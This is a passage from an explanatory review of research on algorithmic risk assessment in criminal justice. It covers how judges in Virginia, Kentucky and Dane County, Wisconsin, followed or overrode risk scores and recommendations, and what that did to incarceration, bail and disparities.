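Stevenson and Doleac found no detectable gain in public safety, although moving prison time from low-risk to high-risk people ought to reduce crime even if the total stays the same. Before the tool was introduced, about 12% of eligible defendants were convicted of a new felony within three years of sentencing. They estimated that the tool raised this share by 0.8 percentage points, a change that could be due to chance. A fall of more than about 0.3 points would be hard to reconcile with the data. When they counted the three years from release instead, the increase was 1.6 points and unlikely to be due to chance, but it was half as large and uncertain when they counted new charges rather than convictions.

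The working paper found no support for one possible explanation, that prison makes people more likely to offend afterwards, which would cancel out the crimes it prevents while they are inside. Defendants just above the cut-off, who got the longer sentences, were less likely to face new felony charges over the next three years and over the next seven.

Weak prediction is a more plausible explanation. The tool's AUC was 0.579, not far above the 0.5 expected from chance. Stevenson and Doleac built their own machine-learning model with more information, including race, and it reached only 0.591. They attribute the low figures partly to the sample, because everyone in it was a nonviolent offender facing a similar sentence, which left few easy comparisons between high-risk and low-risk people. The tool did separate people broadly by risk. At least among those who stayed out of jail, the tenth with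 the highest scores reoffended at a rate about 14 percentage points above the tenth with the lowest. But judges already knew the defendant's age and criminal record, and may have learned little from a score that combined them.

The box also influenced judges less over time. The jump at the cut-off was largest in the first two years, had shrunk by the third, and was mostly too small to distinguish from zero in later years. The share of low-risk defendants whom judges diverted fell from 45–50% in the early years to 35–40% by 2017. Kentucky's bail judges also drifted back towards their old habits after a reform. In Virginia, the effect of the training and publicity that came with the new form may have worn off, or judges may have tried the tool and not found it useful, but the sentencing records are not enough to tell which.

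### Whom the judges spared

Judges' departures from the tool followed a pattern, which gives some evidence of their reasons. Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants with the same risk score and the same guideline sentence before the same judge. They also held constant the risk estimate from their own model and counted a sentence without incarceration as two weeks. The table gives their results as percentages.

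| Defendant | Sentence, other things equal |
|---|---|
| Under 23, compared with older | 23% shorter |
| Woman, compared with man | 12% shorter |
| Married, compared with unmarried | 8% shorter |
| Unemployed, compared with employed | 7% shorter |
| Black, compared with non-Black | 13% longer |

The difference is largest for young people, whom judges treat more leniently than older people with the same score, even though the tool adds points for youth. Differences in criminal record seem to explain little of this, because holding the guideline sentence constant, which also reflects the record, reduces the difference only slightly. Criminal record could matter because a 22-year-old man gets 13 points for his age, so a 45-year-old with the same total must have made up those points elsewhere, perhaps with a longer record that would lead a judge to treat him more harshly.

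Judges might also know of something that makes these young people safer than their scores suggest. The researchers could test this only in part, by checking whether their own, better-informed risk estimate explained the leniency. It explained almost none of it. Judges may still have seen remorse or family support that no database records, but it seems unlikely that these are so much more common among people under 23, who as a group reoffend more.

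Stevenson and Doleac think that the judges were pursuing another aim, leniency toward young defendants. Courts have long given young people milder sentences because they see them as impulsive, easily led and therefore less to blame. Every American state has a separate justice system for minors, and some give special treatment to offenders in their early twenties. At sentencing, youth raises a defendant's predicted risk but lowers his blame. A judge can accept that a 20-year-old is more likely to reoffend than a 40-year-old and still think that the younger man deserves less time in prison.

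This explanation fits the evidence, but sentencing records cannot show what the judges believed. Some may have underestimated how often young people reoffend. The difference matters for studies that count every release of a high-risk person as a prediction error. If judges released some of these people out of mercy, a tool that predicts better will not change those decisions, and the gains estimated in simulations are too large.

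Unemployment may work similarly, since it adds to the score but can make a theft easier to understand. Mercy does not explain the longer sentences for Black defendants. The researchers' own risk model included race, so it should have captured any real difference in reoffending rates, but it did not account for the gap. The working paper suggests that judges may trust the score less when it favours a Black defendant, although differences in plea deals or legal help could also contribute. Introducing the tool did not measurably widen the racial gap across the state. However, among the judges who responded most to the cut-off, sentences for Black defendants rose by about 17% relative to those for white defendants. That estimate relies on a rough method of identifying responsive judges, and the researchers treat it as a warning sign.

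### If judges had always complied

Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had followed every recommendation. Virginia's policy only partly specifies what sentence each kind of defendant should then receive, so they ran several versions. In the simplest, everyone below the cut-off avoids incarceration and everyone else keeps their actual sentence. A stricter version gives each defendant above the cut-off the average sentence for people with the same score and guideline sentence, so that age, sex and race can matter only through the score and the guidelines. Another gives low-risk defendants facing prison a year in a local jail, because Virginia's policy allows a shorter jail term as a form of diversion.

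The results depend a good deal on these choices. According to the appendix, the incarceration rate for eligible defendants would have fallen by 19 percentage points if everyone below the cut-off had stayed out of jail, and by 7 points if those facing prison had gone to jail for a year instead. Full compliance could therefore have achieved the legislature's goal, and judges' discretion is one reason it was not met.

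In practice, the tool raised the chance of incarceration for defendants under 23 by about 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. If judges had fully followed the tool, the gap would have widened by 8 to 16 points, depending on the rule. Under a rule that spares everyone below the cut-off, much of this widening comes from older defendants avoiding incarceration, since few young defendants score low enough to do so. The effect on racial disparities was less stable, ranging from 3 points wider to 2 points narrower, and the researchers could not rule out chance in any version.

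The simulation assumes that nobody else reacts, but prosecutors who knew that a low score guaranteed release might bring different charges or refuse some plea deals. The researchers also did not estimate how much crime full compliance would have prevented or caused, because nobody can observe what a person in prison would have done outside.

If judges had been bound by the risk scores, they would also have lost the power to decide whether youth excuses a crime. A judge can count a defendant's age in his favour and answer for that decision at the hearing. The commission's point table treats youth only as a risk, so a binding rule would have counted it against young defendants without anyone having to argue for doing so.

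### What Virginia's judges say

By 2016, after the tool was revised, drug and property offenders it rated low risk were clearly less likely to be reconvicted than the rest. Among drug offenders, 12% of those rated low risk were convicted of another felony within three years of release, against 44% of the others. Judges still did not follow the tool more closely. In *Assessing Risk*, Garrett and Monahan (2019) examined 7,416 scores from fiscal year 2016 and found that judges gave alternative sentences to 42% of low-risk offenders and 23% of higher-risk ones. About two in five alternative sentences therefore went to people for whom the tool had not recommended one. Nearly half of all alternative sentences included time in a local jail.

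The averages hide large differences between judges and between circuits. One judge gave alternative sentences to 7% of low-risk offenders and another to 85%. Among the judicial circuits with enough cases to compare, the share ranged from 22% to 67%. For a low-risk defendant, the choice of judge could matter more than which side of the cut-off his score fell on.

To find out why, Garrett and Monahan surveyed all of Virginia's circuit judges, and 85 (53%) replied. A strong majority said that they were familiar with the tool and usually considered its results, and agreed that the risk of reoffending should count when they sentence drug and property offenders. Twelve percent were uneasy about using risk assessment at sentencing or preferred their own judgment. One of these judges paid little attention to the worksheets and compared using them to going to a psychic.

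Many judges gave a more practical reason for overriding the tool, which was a shortage of local treatment. Three-quarters rated local programmes, such as outpatient care for addiction, as less than adequate or virtually non-existent. The sentencing data partly support this explanation. Judges gave low-risk offenders a sentence without jail 44% of the time in the circuits with the least treatment available and 71% of the time in those with the most. The circuits may also differ in other ways, so the availability of treatment may not explain the whole gap. But a judge who has nowhere to send an addicted defendant may agree with the prediction and be unable to act on the recommendation, and it would be a mistake to count her decision as distrust of the algorithm.

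Other judges told Stevenson and Doleac that a low score protected their reputations, because they could cite it as a second opinion if someone they released committed a crime. Results from Virginia's separate tool for sex offenders suggest that this protection may affect sentences. That tool could only raise the upper end of the guideline range for high scorers and never recommended leniency. Yet Stevenson and Doleac estimate in their working paper that after it was introduced, people convicted of rape became 5 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated and their sentences fell by about 24%. They suspect that judges felt safer giving a milder sentence when an offender wasn't marked as high-risk. This explanation is plausible but remains a guess, because sex offenders made up only 3% of cases and nobody measured the judges' fear of blame.

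### The same score for a poor man and an affluent one

*Impact of Risk Assessment on Judges' Fairness in Sentencing Relatively Poor Defendants* (Skeem, Scurich and Monahan, 2020) reports an experiment with 340 judges who had sentencing experience. Each judge read one of four randomly assigned descriptions of an invented man convicted of a drug offence, for whom probation, jail and prison were all realistic sentences. Two versions described him as a casual construction worker who had dropped out of high school, and two as a computer technician with a degree. One version in each pair came with a risk assessment that placed him at moderate to high risk. Using invented cases let the researchers change one fact about a defendant and leave the rest alone, which they could not do with court records.

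The table shows the probability that judges chose jail or prison, as quoted in *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice*, Palo Alto University's digest of the article.

| Defendant | Without risk assessment | With risk assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Relatively poor | 45.8% | 61.2% |
| Relatively affluent | 59.5% | 44.4% |

Without the assessment, judges were more lenient to the poor man than to the affluent one. The same information raised the poor man's chance of incarceration by about 15 percentage points and lowered the affluent man's by about as much, so judges who had it were more lenient to the affluent man. The result held when the researchers controlled for the judges' sex, race, politics and jurisdiction.

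Skeem and her colleagues explain this much as Stevenson and Doleac explain leniency toward the young. Poverty can make an offender seem less blameworthy, because he had fewer chances in life, but also more likely to reoffend. A judge who is thinking mainly about blame will go easier on a poor defendant. A risk assessment draws her attention to the future, and the same poverty then counts against him. This is an interpretation of the results, because the experiment did not record what the judges were thinking. Virginia's milder sentences for unemployed defendants do not contradict this explanation. Everyone in that comparison had a score, so the comparison cannot show how judges would have treated them without one.

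The researchers deliberately chose a borderline case because a judge's impressions have the most room to affect the sentence there. They warn that the effect is probably weaker in a real courtroom, where the judge has a fuller file and meets the defendant. It may also differ for other crimes and for low-risk defendants.

The average for the two men was about 53% with or without the assessment, even though the assessment changed many decisions in both directions. Virginia's incarceration rate similarly stayed flat while the mix of defendants who were incarcerated changed. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from their review that decision aids have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. That may be true of overall rates and still be a poor guide to a particular defendant's outcome.

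Neither set of judges simply followed the score. Virginia's judges overrode most recommendations of diversion. Those in the experiment did not move both men's sentences in the same direction, even though the two men had the same assessment. Yet the score still influenced them, in a way that a rule against deference would not prevent. A judge who sends the construction worker to jail can truthfully say that she weighed the assessment with everything else and made up her own mind, without noticing that it led her to see his poverty as a sign of danger rather than an excuse.

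## Kentucky: a law that recommended release for most defendants

Kentucky's bail judges already had access to defendants' risk levels when the legislature attached a recommendation to those levels in June 2011. The recommendation gave judges no new facts about a defendant, but it gave them someone else to blame if a release went wrong. Kentucky therefore offers the closest field evidence on whether advice changes decisions by changing who takes the blame. Virginia's courts adopted the statewide score and its recommendation together, so it is hard to tell whether judges there responded to the information or to the official advice.

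### A decision by telephone

After an arrest in Kentucky, an officer of the state's pretrial service interviews the defendant and calculates a risk score. Within 24 hours of the booking, the officer telephones a judge, who decides in a few minutes whether the defendant must post money to leave jail. Kentucky has made these decisions by telephone since 1976 because people in parts of the state live far from a courthouse. The defendant is not on the call, and no prosecutor has reviewed the case, since the police file the charges. Albright listened to eight sample calls available on the service's website in 2019. The officers gave the defendant's name and age, the risk information, the charges and the police report's account of the incident.

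From March 2011 to June 2013, officers calculated the score from twelve yes-or-no questions.

| Fact about the defendant | Points |
|---|---|
| Charged with a new offence while another case is pending | 7 |
| Earlier conviction for felony escape | 3 |
| No verified local address and year's residence in the area | 2 |
| Missed a court date in a felony or misdemeanour case | 2 |
| Earlier misdemeanour convictions | 2 |
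| History of drug or alcohol abuse | 2 |
| No verified means of support | 1 |
| Current charge is a class A, B or C felony | 1 |
| Missed a court date in a criminal traffic case | 1 |
| Earlier felony convictions | 1 |
| Earlier convictions for violent crime | 1 |
| On probation or parole for a felony | 1 |

A total of 0 to 5 points counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. The judge heard only the risk level. A man with a pending case (7 points), earlier misdemeanour convictions (2), a missed court date (2) and no verified income (1) had 12 points, which made him a moderate risk. The officer could verify his address only if at least five people, reached through the man's mobile phone, confirmed it. If only four did, he got two more points and became high risk.

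### What the legislature changed

Kentucky's jails and prisons filled up during the 2000s, at a growing cost to the state. The legislature responded with House Bill 463, which took effect on 8 June 2011. It recommended release without money bail for every defendant at low or moderate risk and made no recommendation for those at high risk. It also required judges to consider the risk level, which officers had previously been free to leave out when they called a judge. The twelve questions, points and risk levels stayed the same.

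Judges could override the recommendation if they gave a reason. In practice, a judge only had to say a few words to the officer, such as "flight risk".

The recommendation was far more lenient than judges had been before the law. About 90% of cases fell into the low and moderate levels, but judges had released only 32% of defendants without money bail. Albright therefore puts the cut-off that would have matched their practice at 4 rather than 14. Setting it at 14 was a policy choice, because a legislature that wanted more money bail could have used the same predictions and set it at 2.

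### More people released without money, few more people released

Stevenson (2018) studied the law's effects in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*. According to a report on her study by the news site The Intercept (2020), the share of defendants released without having to post money rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the change. The increase was larger for people at low or moderate risk. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of the increase had disappeared, and Stevenson told the site that judges "were going back to their prior ways."

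The number of people released from jail changed much less. In a brief for the American Constitution Society, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) report that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by four percentage points, from 63% to 67%. It would have risen by 37 points if judges had followed every recommendation. Within a couple of years, the rate was lower than before the reform.

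Release without money bail can rise much faster than release itself because many people pay their bail. If a judge stops requiring $500 bail from 13 defendants, nine of whom would have paid it, releases without money bail rise by 13 but total releases rise by only four. The other nine still benefit because they no longer have to pay. A change in policing may also have held down the overall release rate. The same law required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanours, so some people whom judges would have released quickly never reached jail and were not counted in the rate.

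Stevenson found that missed court dates and pretrial crime also increased. The law had no effect on racial disparities in pretrial detention once she accounted for regional differences in trends. That adjustment matters because Black and white Kentuckians are distributed differently across the state. If judges in mostly white counties became more lenient than judges in Louisville, white defendants would gain more on average even if every judge treated both groups alike.

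Local practice varies widely. The Kentucky Center for Economic Policy's *Disparate Justice* found that nearly 60% of cases were subject to money bail, and argues that where people live determines whether they stay in jail. Stevenson and Doleac found similar differences between judges. Some released more than 70% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, while others released almost none that way. The median judge released 37% without money bail, overriding the recommendation about two-thirds of the time.

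Ashley Spalding, the centre's research director, told The Intercept that judges were "overriding the findings of the risk assessment tool". But some of them may have accepted the finding and rejected only the legislature's policy.

### Advice without new information

If judges use the tool only to predict what a defendant will do, a recommendation that follows from a risk level they already know should not change their decisions. If it does, it must be affecting something other than their predictions.

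Albright used the 2011 law to test this. Her data cover judges' first bail decisions from 18 March 2011, when the state last adjusted the checklist, to 30 June 2013, after which Kentucky switched to the PSA. She puts the sample at about 131,000 cases, although her main results table lists 142,466. She left out offences for which police were supposed to stop making arrests, so that the change in policing would not distort the comparison.

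She first compared low- and moderate-risk defendants, who got the new recommendation, with high-risk defendants, who did not. Before the law, judges released 31% of the low- and moderate-risk group without money bail. Afterwards, that share rose by about 15 or 16 percentage points relative to the high-risk group, an increase of roughly half. The rise was between 10 and 20 points at every score from 0 to 13, with no similar rise in the high-risk group.

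Albright found no sign that the two groups were already diverging before the law, but she had less than three months of data from that period. Using older data would have mixed scores from two versions of the checklist.

Her other comparison, like the one in Virginia, focuses on defendants close to the cut-off. After the law, defendants with 13 points were 12.7 percentage points more likely to be released without money bail than those with 14. The recommendation cannot explain that whole gap, because people with 14 points also carry the label "high" and are more likely to have an earlier felony conviction. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting that leaves 6.2 percentage points for the recommendation, an increase of about 40% over the 16% release rate among people with 14 points.

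The law also made the risk level a compulsory part of the call. If some judges had never heard the levels before, part of the 6.2 points could come from the label "moderate" rather than the recommendation. To find out how common this was, Albright compared defendants on either side of the line between low and moderate risk. Both groups got the same recommendation, so only the label could explain a wider gap between them after the law. The gap was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it. Dividing the first figure by the second suggests that judges used the levels in about 80% of cases before the law.

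The remaining 20% can explain only a small part of the effect. The 6.5-point gap at the upper cut-off before the law combined the effect of an earlier felony conviction with 80% of the full effect of the label. Even if felony convictions had no effect, the full effect of the label could be at most 6.5 ÷ 0.8, or about 8.1 points. A fifth of that is 1.6 points, and subtracting it from 6.2 leaves 4.6. The recommendation itself therefore raised release without money bail by between 4.6 and 6.2 points, or 30–40%. This calculation assumes that judges consulted the levels equally often at both cut-offs, and that those who had ignored the levels would have reacted to them as the others did. The estimates for the months before the law are also noisy, so the range is approximate.

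A simpler check does not need these assumptions. In 7% of cases, the defendant was under arrest for a misdemeanour and had zero points, meaning no criminal history and no other risk factor. A judge could tell from the call that such a person was low risk, so the label "low" should have made little difference. Yet release without money bail rose by 14 to 15 percentage points for this group too, from 66%. Judges probably learned nothing new about these defendants in June 2011 that would explain the rise.

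Albright cites two other studies that suggest official recommendations influence decisions. When US Immigration and Customs Enforcement removed release recommendations from its risk tool, its release rate fell by half, though the agency changed the tool's predictions at the same time. Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) studied cases in which someone had miscalculated the sentence recommended by guidelines, and found that recommendations that were mistakenly high or low still affected the sentences judges imposed.

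### How blame enters the decision

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation made it less costly for judges to be wrong in public. In her model, a judge compares what each choice is likely to cost her. Money bail may keep the defendant in jail, which she counts as a cost. Release may lead to a missed hearing or a new crime, and people will blame her for it. She sets money bail when

Pr(detained) × cost of detention < Pr(misconduct) × blame for misconduct.

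Pr(detained) is the chance that the defendant stays in jail if the judge sets money bail. Pr(misconduct) is the chance that the defendant misses court or is arrested again if the judge releases him.

Suppose a defendant given money bail has a 50% chance of being detained, and a released defendant has a 10% risk of misconduct. The judge gives detention a weight of 1 and blame for misconduct a weight of 10, and she chooses the option with the lower expected total. Money bail comes to 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and release to 0.1 × 10 = 1.0, so she sets money bail. Suppose the legislature then recommends release, and she expects people to blame lawmakers for part of any bad outcome. If her share of the blame falls to 4, release comes to 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, and she releases the defendant, though she still puts his risk at 10%.

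The recommendation changes the outcome only for defendants whose risk is between 5% and 12.5%. With blame at 10, this judge releases people whose risk is below 5%, because 0.05 × 10 equals the 0.5 she loses by setting money bail. With blame at 4, she releases people below 12.5%. Someone at 3% would have been released anyway, and someone at 20% still has to post money. She defers to the recommendation for those in between, even though she trusts the tool no more than before.

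In the model, a released defendant who commits a crime is a visible failure, but if a judge jails someone who would have caused no trouble, nobody can find out, because he never gets the chance to show it. The model also assumes that a judge faces no consequences when a defendant posts money bail and then reoffends, since people will think she was right to be strict. That is probably too simple, because a judge can face criticism for setting bail too low. Albright cites the district attorney in Milwaukee, who faced calls for his removal after a man released on low bail committed a lethal crime. His critics complained, among other things, that the bail was inconsistent with the man's risk assessment.

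That case suggests that a recommendation can also increase the blame a judge faces, as in Surden's example of a judge who releases a defendant despite a high score. Kentucky's law could only reduce blame, because it never recommended money bail.

### Other reasons to follow a recommendation

Albright inferred from judges' decisions that they expected less blame when they followed the law. Her data don't measure what judges feared, or whether voters or newspapers treated them more gently when they did. Other researchers have asked the public about blame in survey experiments and interviewed judges about their reputations. Several other motives would produce the same decisions. The table takes the judge from the example and changes one thing at a time.

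| Effect of the recommendation | Cost of money bail | Cost of release | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.1 × 10 = 1.0 | Money bail |
| Less blame if the release goes badly | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 | Release |
| Judge takes detention more seriously | 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25 | 0.1 × 10 = 1.0 | Release |
| Overriding has its own cost of 0.6 | 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 | 0.1 × 10 = 1.0 | Release |

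In the third row, the judge obeys the legislature. She thinks elected lawmakers are entitled to decide how bad it is to jail a person before trial, and she adopts their view. The decision depends only on the ratio between the harm of detention and the blame for misconduct, which is 0.25 in both the second and third rows. Bail records alone therefore cannot show whether a judge feels protected from blame or bound by the law. The difference matters for responsibility because the obedient judge would make the same decision even if nobody could ever blame her, and she can defend it openly as an application of the law.

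Obedience to the legislature probably explains some of the increase, but it can't have been a strong motive for most judges, because after the law they still demanded money from about half of the defendants whom the legislature wanted released without it. The wide differences between judges don't show which motive mattered more, since judges may differ in their respect for the legislature as much as in their fear of criticism.

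The last row of the table is the effort of giving a reason. Saying "flight risk" takes a second, so that effort seems too small to explain a 50% increase unless many judges were nearly indifferent. But having to state a reason may deter a judge who doesn't have one, and "flight risk" is hard to say credibly about a defendant with a misdemeanour charge and zero points. If that is why judges released more of these people, the law worked by making judges justify themselves, which is nearly the opposite of protecting them from blame.

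Habit is another possible explanation, and these easiest cases give it some support. Before the law, a third of the defendants with zero points and a misdemeanour charge had to post money, although a judge who carefully weighed the risk of blame would have had little to fear from them. Albright's model can account for this if the sums were small and nearly everyone paid, because money bail would then have seldom led to detention and had almost no downside for the judge. But it seems at least as likely that some judges set a customary amount for a given charge without much thought. A new official default could disrupt that routine for a while, especially in a call that lasted only a few minutes.

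The decline that Stevenson found in the law's effect also fits an explanation based on habit better than one based on blame. If the recommendation had worked by protecting judges from blame, its effect should have lasted, because the legislature did not withdraw it and a judge could still cite it in 2016. Judges may have learned that citing it did not spare them criticism, but they may just as well have drifted back to their usual practice as publicity about the law died down. Albright's data end in June 2013, before much of this decline, and the switch to the PSA the next month makes the later years harder to interpret.

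One way to test for fear of blame is to study judges when blame would harm them most. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied bail judges who faced competitive partisan elections. These judges were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain high-risk defendants just before an election, but their release decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards. Pretrial misconduct hardly changed, so the extra compliance did not make the decisions noticeably better.

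The risk scores did not become more informative in the weeks before the vote, so the pattern is hard to explain without the judges' concern for their jobs. It shows that political pressure can change how often a judge follows an algorithm. It is weaker evidence that judges use the algorithm as reputational cover, because judges who want to look tough before an election might detain more people whatever the tool recommends. Stevenson and Doleac cite research finding that judges gave harsher sentences as re-election approached. Data on recommendations to release would separate the two explanations, because a judge who wants cover should also follow those more often before an election, while a judge who wants to look tough should follow them less often.

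Stevenson and Doleac had suggested that risk scores could give judges "political cover" for lenient decisions, but they thought the pressure of elections had mostly been stronger in Kentucky. Voters may punish a judge for releasing someone who commits a crime and never notice the people she jails needlessly. They contrast Kentucky with New Jersey, where jail populations fell steeply after a bail reform that included risk assessment. New Jersey's governors appoint its judges, and two governors in a row had championed the reform. The comparison is suggestive, but New Jersey changed much more than its risk tool, so the appointment of judges may not be why its jail populations fell.

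There is strong evidence that Kentucky's recommendation influenced judges, but only circumstantial evidence that it did so by shielding them from blame. Some judges probably wanted that protection, while others followed the law out of duty or because it was the new default.

### Who answers for which decision

Albright's figures show that judges would have released about 31 of every 100 defendants at low or moderate risk without money bail even if the law had not passed. The law changed judges' decisions to release without money bail for up to 16 more, and the other 53 or so still had to post money.

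If one of the 47 released defendants commits a robbery, the judge can truthfully say that she followed the legislature's recommendation. But the recommendation changed the decision for at most 16 of them. She would have released the other 31 anyway, and the recommendation gives her an excuse in those cases too. Reporters and voters cannot tell which group a defendant belongs to, and the judge may not know either.

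The legislature can fairly take part of the blame for the additional releases, since it chose a cut-off that covered nine in ten cases. Responsibility is clearer here than in Wisconsin, where a private company kept the formula secret and nobody had officially decided how a high COMPAS score should affect a sentence.

The judge rejected the recommendation for the 53 defendants who had to post money, so the decision was plainly her own, and some of them stayed in jail because of it. In an earlier study, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90% of the judges they examined did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm, apparently because they used relevant facts that it lacked.

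Many of Kentucky's judges evidently disagreed with the cut-off itself, which may be another reason they overrode the recommendation. A better prediction would not have changed their minds. A defendant who was not on the call and hears afterwards that he is a "flight risk" cannot tell whether the judge knew something about him or just thought the legislature had been too lenient.

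## Dane County: a randomised trial of giving the judge a score

From 2017 to 2019, Dane County, Wisconsin, gave the court the PSA in about half of its bail hearings, chosen at random, and withheld it in the rest. This was a more direct test than was possible in Virginia and Kentucky, where researchers had to infer a recommendation's effect from a change in the law or a jump at a cut-off. Imai, Jiang and colleagues write in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2022) that they believe this was the first randomised trial in real courts of how algorithmic risk scores affect judges' decisions.

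### How the trial worked

People arrested in Dane County go to jail and soon appear before a court commissioner, a judicial officer who sets the terms of their release. The statistical papers on the trial call this officer "the judge". The commissioner mainly chooses between a signature bond, which is a signed promise to return, and cash bail, which is a deposit with the court. Wisconsin has no bail bond companies to put up the money for a fee. The commissioner's choice doesn't fully determine who stays in jail. Some people pay their bail, and others sign a bond but remain locked up because immigration or another authority has asked the jail to hold them.

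A clerk numbered the cases in order of arrival, and nobody else knew which number came next, so prosecutors could not choose which group a case joined. Court staff calculated the PSA for every case. If the case number ended in an even digit, they gave the commissioner a printout with the scores for missing court and new crime, the violence flag, and the criminal history and age used to calculate them. The printout also gave a recommendation from the Decision Making Framework, a local formula that combined the scores with the county's policies, resources and tolerance for risk.

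The commissioner could ignore the recommendation. In odd-numbered cases, the commissioner got no printout but still had a police officer's sworn account of the incident and heard from the lawyers.

A county memo, Clark-Bernhardt's *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (2019), says that the lawyers on both sides also received the printout. Some of the printout's effect may have come from prosecutors who asked for less or defence lawyers who argued harder. The trial cannot separate the effect of new information from the effect of official advice, which Albright tried to do in Kentucky, because both were on the same printout.

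Urban Milwaukee's *Algorithms Can Decide Pre-Trial Jail* describes one hearing during the trial. A man with three pending misdemeanour cases had spent 11 days in jail. On the PSA, he scored 4 out of 6 for risk of missing court and 3 out of 6 for risk of new crime, with no violence flag, and the recommendation was a signature bond. The prosecution wanted $300 in cash, which his lawyer doubted he could have paid. Commissioner Asmus called it "a close call" and decided to "go along with the Public Safety Assessment". A single hearing cannot show whether Asmus would have granted the signature bond without the PSA.

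### What the recommendation changed

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) covers 1,891 cases from the trial's first year, including only each person's first arrest in the study. The table sorts them by recommendation and decision.

| Recommendation | Decision | PSA not shown (943 cases) | PSA shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 510 | 543 |
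| Signature bond | Cash bail | 89 | 70 |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 195 | 162 |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 | 173 |

Without the PSA printout, the judge's decision matched the unseen recommendation in 659 of 943 cases (69.9%). With it, the two matched in 716 of 948 cases (75.5%). Showing the judge the printout therefore raised agreement by an estimated 5.6 percentage points. The standard error is 2.0 points, so the true figure probably lies between about 1.7 and 9.5.

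The commissioner overrode the PSA's recommendation in 24.5% of the cases where it was shown. Most of the agreement in the other 75.5% would have happened anyway, because the commissioner's decisions matched the recommendation almost 70% of the time even when it was not shown. The paper's statement that the judge "goes against" the recommendations in slightly more than 30% of cases refers to these unseen recommendations, so it does not mean that the commissioner followed the PSA in the other 70%.

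The PSA's influence looks larger as a share of the decisions it could have brought into line with its recommendation. Without the printout, the commissioner would have departed from the recommendation in about 30 of every 100 cases, and the printout changed the decision in between five and six of those 30. If the printout never moved a decision away from the recommendation, the commissioner deferred to it in nearly one in five of the cases where deference was possible.

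The changes went in both directions. Where the formula recommended cash bail, the commissioner imposed it in 43.3% of cases without the printout and 51.6% with it. Where the formula recommended a signature bond, the commissioner imposed cash bail in 14.9% of cases without the printout and 11.4% with it. Among the 948 cases with a printout, about 28 more people got cash bail in the first group and about 21 fewer in the second. These shifts nearly cancel out, so the overall share of people with cash bail was 25.2% without the printout and 25.6% with it.

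This explains why Imai and colleagues, who used nearly the same data, reported little overall effect on decisions. They compared the average decision in the two groups, which can stay the same while individual decisions change. They did notice a possible difference between the sexes. In their counts, 79.1% of women got a signature bond without the PSA and 83.8% with it, compared with 73.6% and 71.8% of men. The PSA does not use a person's sex, and changes this small could easily be chance.

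### Mistakes that nobody can see

Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested whether the PSA made decisions more accurate. They treated each decision as a prediction of how the person would behave on a signature bond. A decision counted as an error if the commissioner granted a signature bond to someone who then missed court or committed a new crime, or required cash from someone who would have done neither on a signature bond.

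Once a commissioner sets cash bail, nobody can observe how the defendant would have behaved on a signature bond, so nobody can tell which demands for cash were needless. A commissioner who demanded cash from everyone would appear to make no mistakes. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which outcomes they can observe.

Random assignment partly gets around the problem. Since only the case number determined who got a printout, about the same share of people in each group would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. That share is unknown, but if more of these people got a signature bond in one group, fewer of them must have got cash bail there. The counts of new crimes that Imai and colleagues published illustrate this.

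| Decision and outcome | PSA not shown | PSA shown |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, no new crime | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
| Signature bond, new crime | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
| Cash bail | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |

With the PSA, the share of people who got a signature bond and committed no new crime was 0.7 percentage points higher, so the share who needlessly faced cash bail must have been about 0.7 points lower. The share who got a signature bond and committed a new crime was 1.1 points lower. Together, these two errors fell by a little under two points, a difference that chance could easily produce in groups of this size. The same calculation for missed court dates and for violent crime gives small increases in errors.

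In their fuller analysis, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the error rate for any of the three outcomes. The commissioner agreed with the formula more often after seeing the PSA, but did not get detectably better at predicting them. Using new crime as the outcome, they also estimated when to show the PSA. The best rule they found would show it only for people with fairly high scores and a violence flag, and would prevent about one error per 100 cases compared with never showing it.

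### If the formula had decided alone

Commissioners decided every case in the trial, but the researchers knew what the formula would have recommended in each. They could see how a person behaved on a signature bond only if the commissioner granted one. When the formula recommended a signature bond and the commissioner demanded cash instead, they did not know how the person would have behaved on one, so they calculated the best and worst results the formula could have had.

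Even with this uncertainty, following the formula would have led to needless cash bail much more often than the commissioner's decisions did, especially for non-white defendants. It would not clearly have reduced the opposite error of failing to require cash when it was needed. If both errors count equally, the formula's overall error rate was significantly higher than the commissioner's for violent crime. The paper's introduction also reports this for missed court dates, but its detailed results mention only violent crime.

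Whether the commissioner or the formula does better depends on how much weight each kind of error is given. When the outcome is violent crime, the commissioner does better if one needless demand for cash counts at least 0.35 times as much as one signature bond that ends in a violent crime. For missed court dates, a needless demand must count at least 1.63 times as much as a missed hearing. Below those values, the data do not show which is better. The researchers tried ratios from 0.01 to 100, and the formula was not clearly better at any of them.

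This result is weaker evidence about the quality of the PSA's predictions than it seems. The formula recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, but only about 6% of the people in the study committed a new violent crime. If roughly 6% would have done so on a signature bond, the formula had to be wrong in at least 30 of every 100 cases, however well the scores ranked people. Giving everyone a signature bond would be wrong in only about six, fewer than either the formula or the commissioner. Local officials chose the formula, and a higher cut-off would have produced fewer needless demands for cash with the same scores.

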